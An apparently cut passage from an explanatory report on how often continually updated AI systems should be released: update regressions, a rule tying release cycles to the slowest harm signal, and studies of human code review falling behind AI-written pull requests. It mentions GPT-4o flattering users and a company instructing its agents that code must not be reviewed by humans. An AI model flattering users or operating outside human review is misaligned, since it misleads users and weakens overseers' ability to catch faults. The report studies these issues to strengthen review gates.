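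The method wrote 83–99% of a collection of real facts into published models. But over a cycle of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 13.7 points, including 8.2 points after the first update. Training can also look successful when it isn't. When a model was taught a programming library it already partly knew, the training error fell normally, but the model's accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, compared with 10.7 for less familiar libraries.

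Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the released model remain valid after an update. Their method lets the operator roll back an update exactly, but it doesn't replace the gate.

#### What each design still needs

| Design | What changes | How soon | What still needs a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablan and colleagues' memory | Written lessons | After each attempt | Every lesson that other customers' conversations will use |
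| Kim and colleagues' guardrail | Written rules on what to allow | Daily | Each new set of rules, especially any that allow more |
| Liu and colleagues' updates | Weights, within rounding limits | After each training run | The updated model, including skills the training didn't cover |

The gate for written lessons can be quick, because people can again focus on requests where the old and new versions disagree. Abbas and colleagues suggest comparing only the type of outcome, such as "hand over to staff" or "authorise". This comparison misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one of the same type, so the team also has to check correctness.

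### Matching the cycle to the slowest warning

Offline tests miss some faults, so part of the evidence about a version arrives only after release. Suppose the shop releases a version every c days, a share p of versions has a hidden fault, and each fault takes s days to show. The average number of undiscovered faults in service is then:

p × s / c

If 1% of versions have a fault that takes 60 days to show, a system will have an average of 0.09 undiscovered faults at any given time with weekly releases, and 2.9 with releases every five hours.

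That comparison makes fast loops look worse than they are if smaller updates have fewer faults. If a five-hourly update were 34 times less likely to contain one, the averages would be equal. But by the time the warning came, the shop would have released 288 more versions rather than eight or nine. Many would have been trained on conversations with the faulty version, and the last version known to be free of the fault would be two months old.

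This suggests a practical rule, which rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment: a cycle should not outrun the slowest signal of a harm it could cause. For each possible harm, the team finds the earliest dependable signal, and then the longest of those waits sets the minimum time between releases:

minimum cycle = the largest value of (time to collect enough cases + time for the harm to show)

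The rule limits how soon the shop can release another change that might cause the same harm. It doesn't delay the first release of a tested fix. If another fault turns up in the meantime, the shop can roll back or send the affected cases to staff.

Cursor's five-hour cycle is long enough to satisfy the rule for edits that users immediately reject, because users usually respond within an hour. It's far too short for security flaws that take months to appear. It would also have been too short for GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI took about three days to recognise. At Cursor's pace, 14 more releases could have gone out in that time.

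Cursor may also have to wait longer for ordinary feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user sees the result. If a task takes eight hours, a five-hour cycle would replace each version before its first results came back.

### Three changes to the refund assistant

Suppose reviewers need three days to spot an unwelcome change in tone, and missing parcels can take three weeks to turn up. The rule gives very different cycles:

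| What the update may change | Harm with the slowest signal | Wait for a dependable signal | Shortest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Flattery that customers enjoy | 3 days of blind comparisons by reviewers | Twice a week |
| Refund decisions | Refunds for parcels that later arrive | 14 days to collect cases, then 21 days for parcels to turn up | Five weeks |
| Safety filter | Fraud that nobody discovers | Possibly forever | No automatic cycle |

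The shop can speed up tone changes by limiting what an update can do. If an update can only choose among six styles the shop has already tested, the assistant could switch styles every hour.

The same approach works for refund decisions. If an update affects only whether the assistant looks up the delivery, reviewers can see the result in the log the next day. The shop doesn't have to wait for parcels to turn up, so the cycle falls to about 15 days. When the shop changes its official refund policy, managers know the date in advance, so the team can build and test the new version early and release it on the day.

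Honest customers will complain within days if a new safety filter rule blocks too much, but a successful fraudster won't report one that allows too much. The safety staff could therefore add a temporary block within minutes during an attack, but put any loosening through the full tests. Kim and colleagues' guardrail can require more evidence for rules that allow an action than for rules that refuse one, but their simulations didn't show how well this controls the balance between wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing actions.

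### Whether human reviewers keep up

A loop can also run faster than people can check it. The best evidence comes from software development, where a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request" and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

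Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This pattern suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention, although an approval without comment can still follow a careful reading.

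The company's basic measures of quality didn't get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the main code fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss some defects and incidents. Because the company gave its staff unlimited AI tools, other companies may see smaller effects.

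Other work points to the same pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites a study that found many AI-written pull requests got no review. Some companies have chosen to do without human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

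Somebody has to read the results and objections before approving a model update. Suppose that takes the refund shop's manager three hours per candidate. A new candidate every five hours would require about 100 hours of reading a week. If the manager has ten hours, the shop can approve about three candidates a week, however quickly it can train and test them. To go faster without weakening the review, it could leave low-risk changes, such as a switch between tested tones, to an automatic gate and keep the manager's ten hours for changes that affect refunds.
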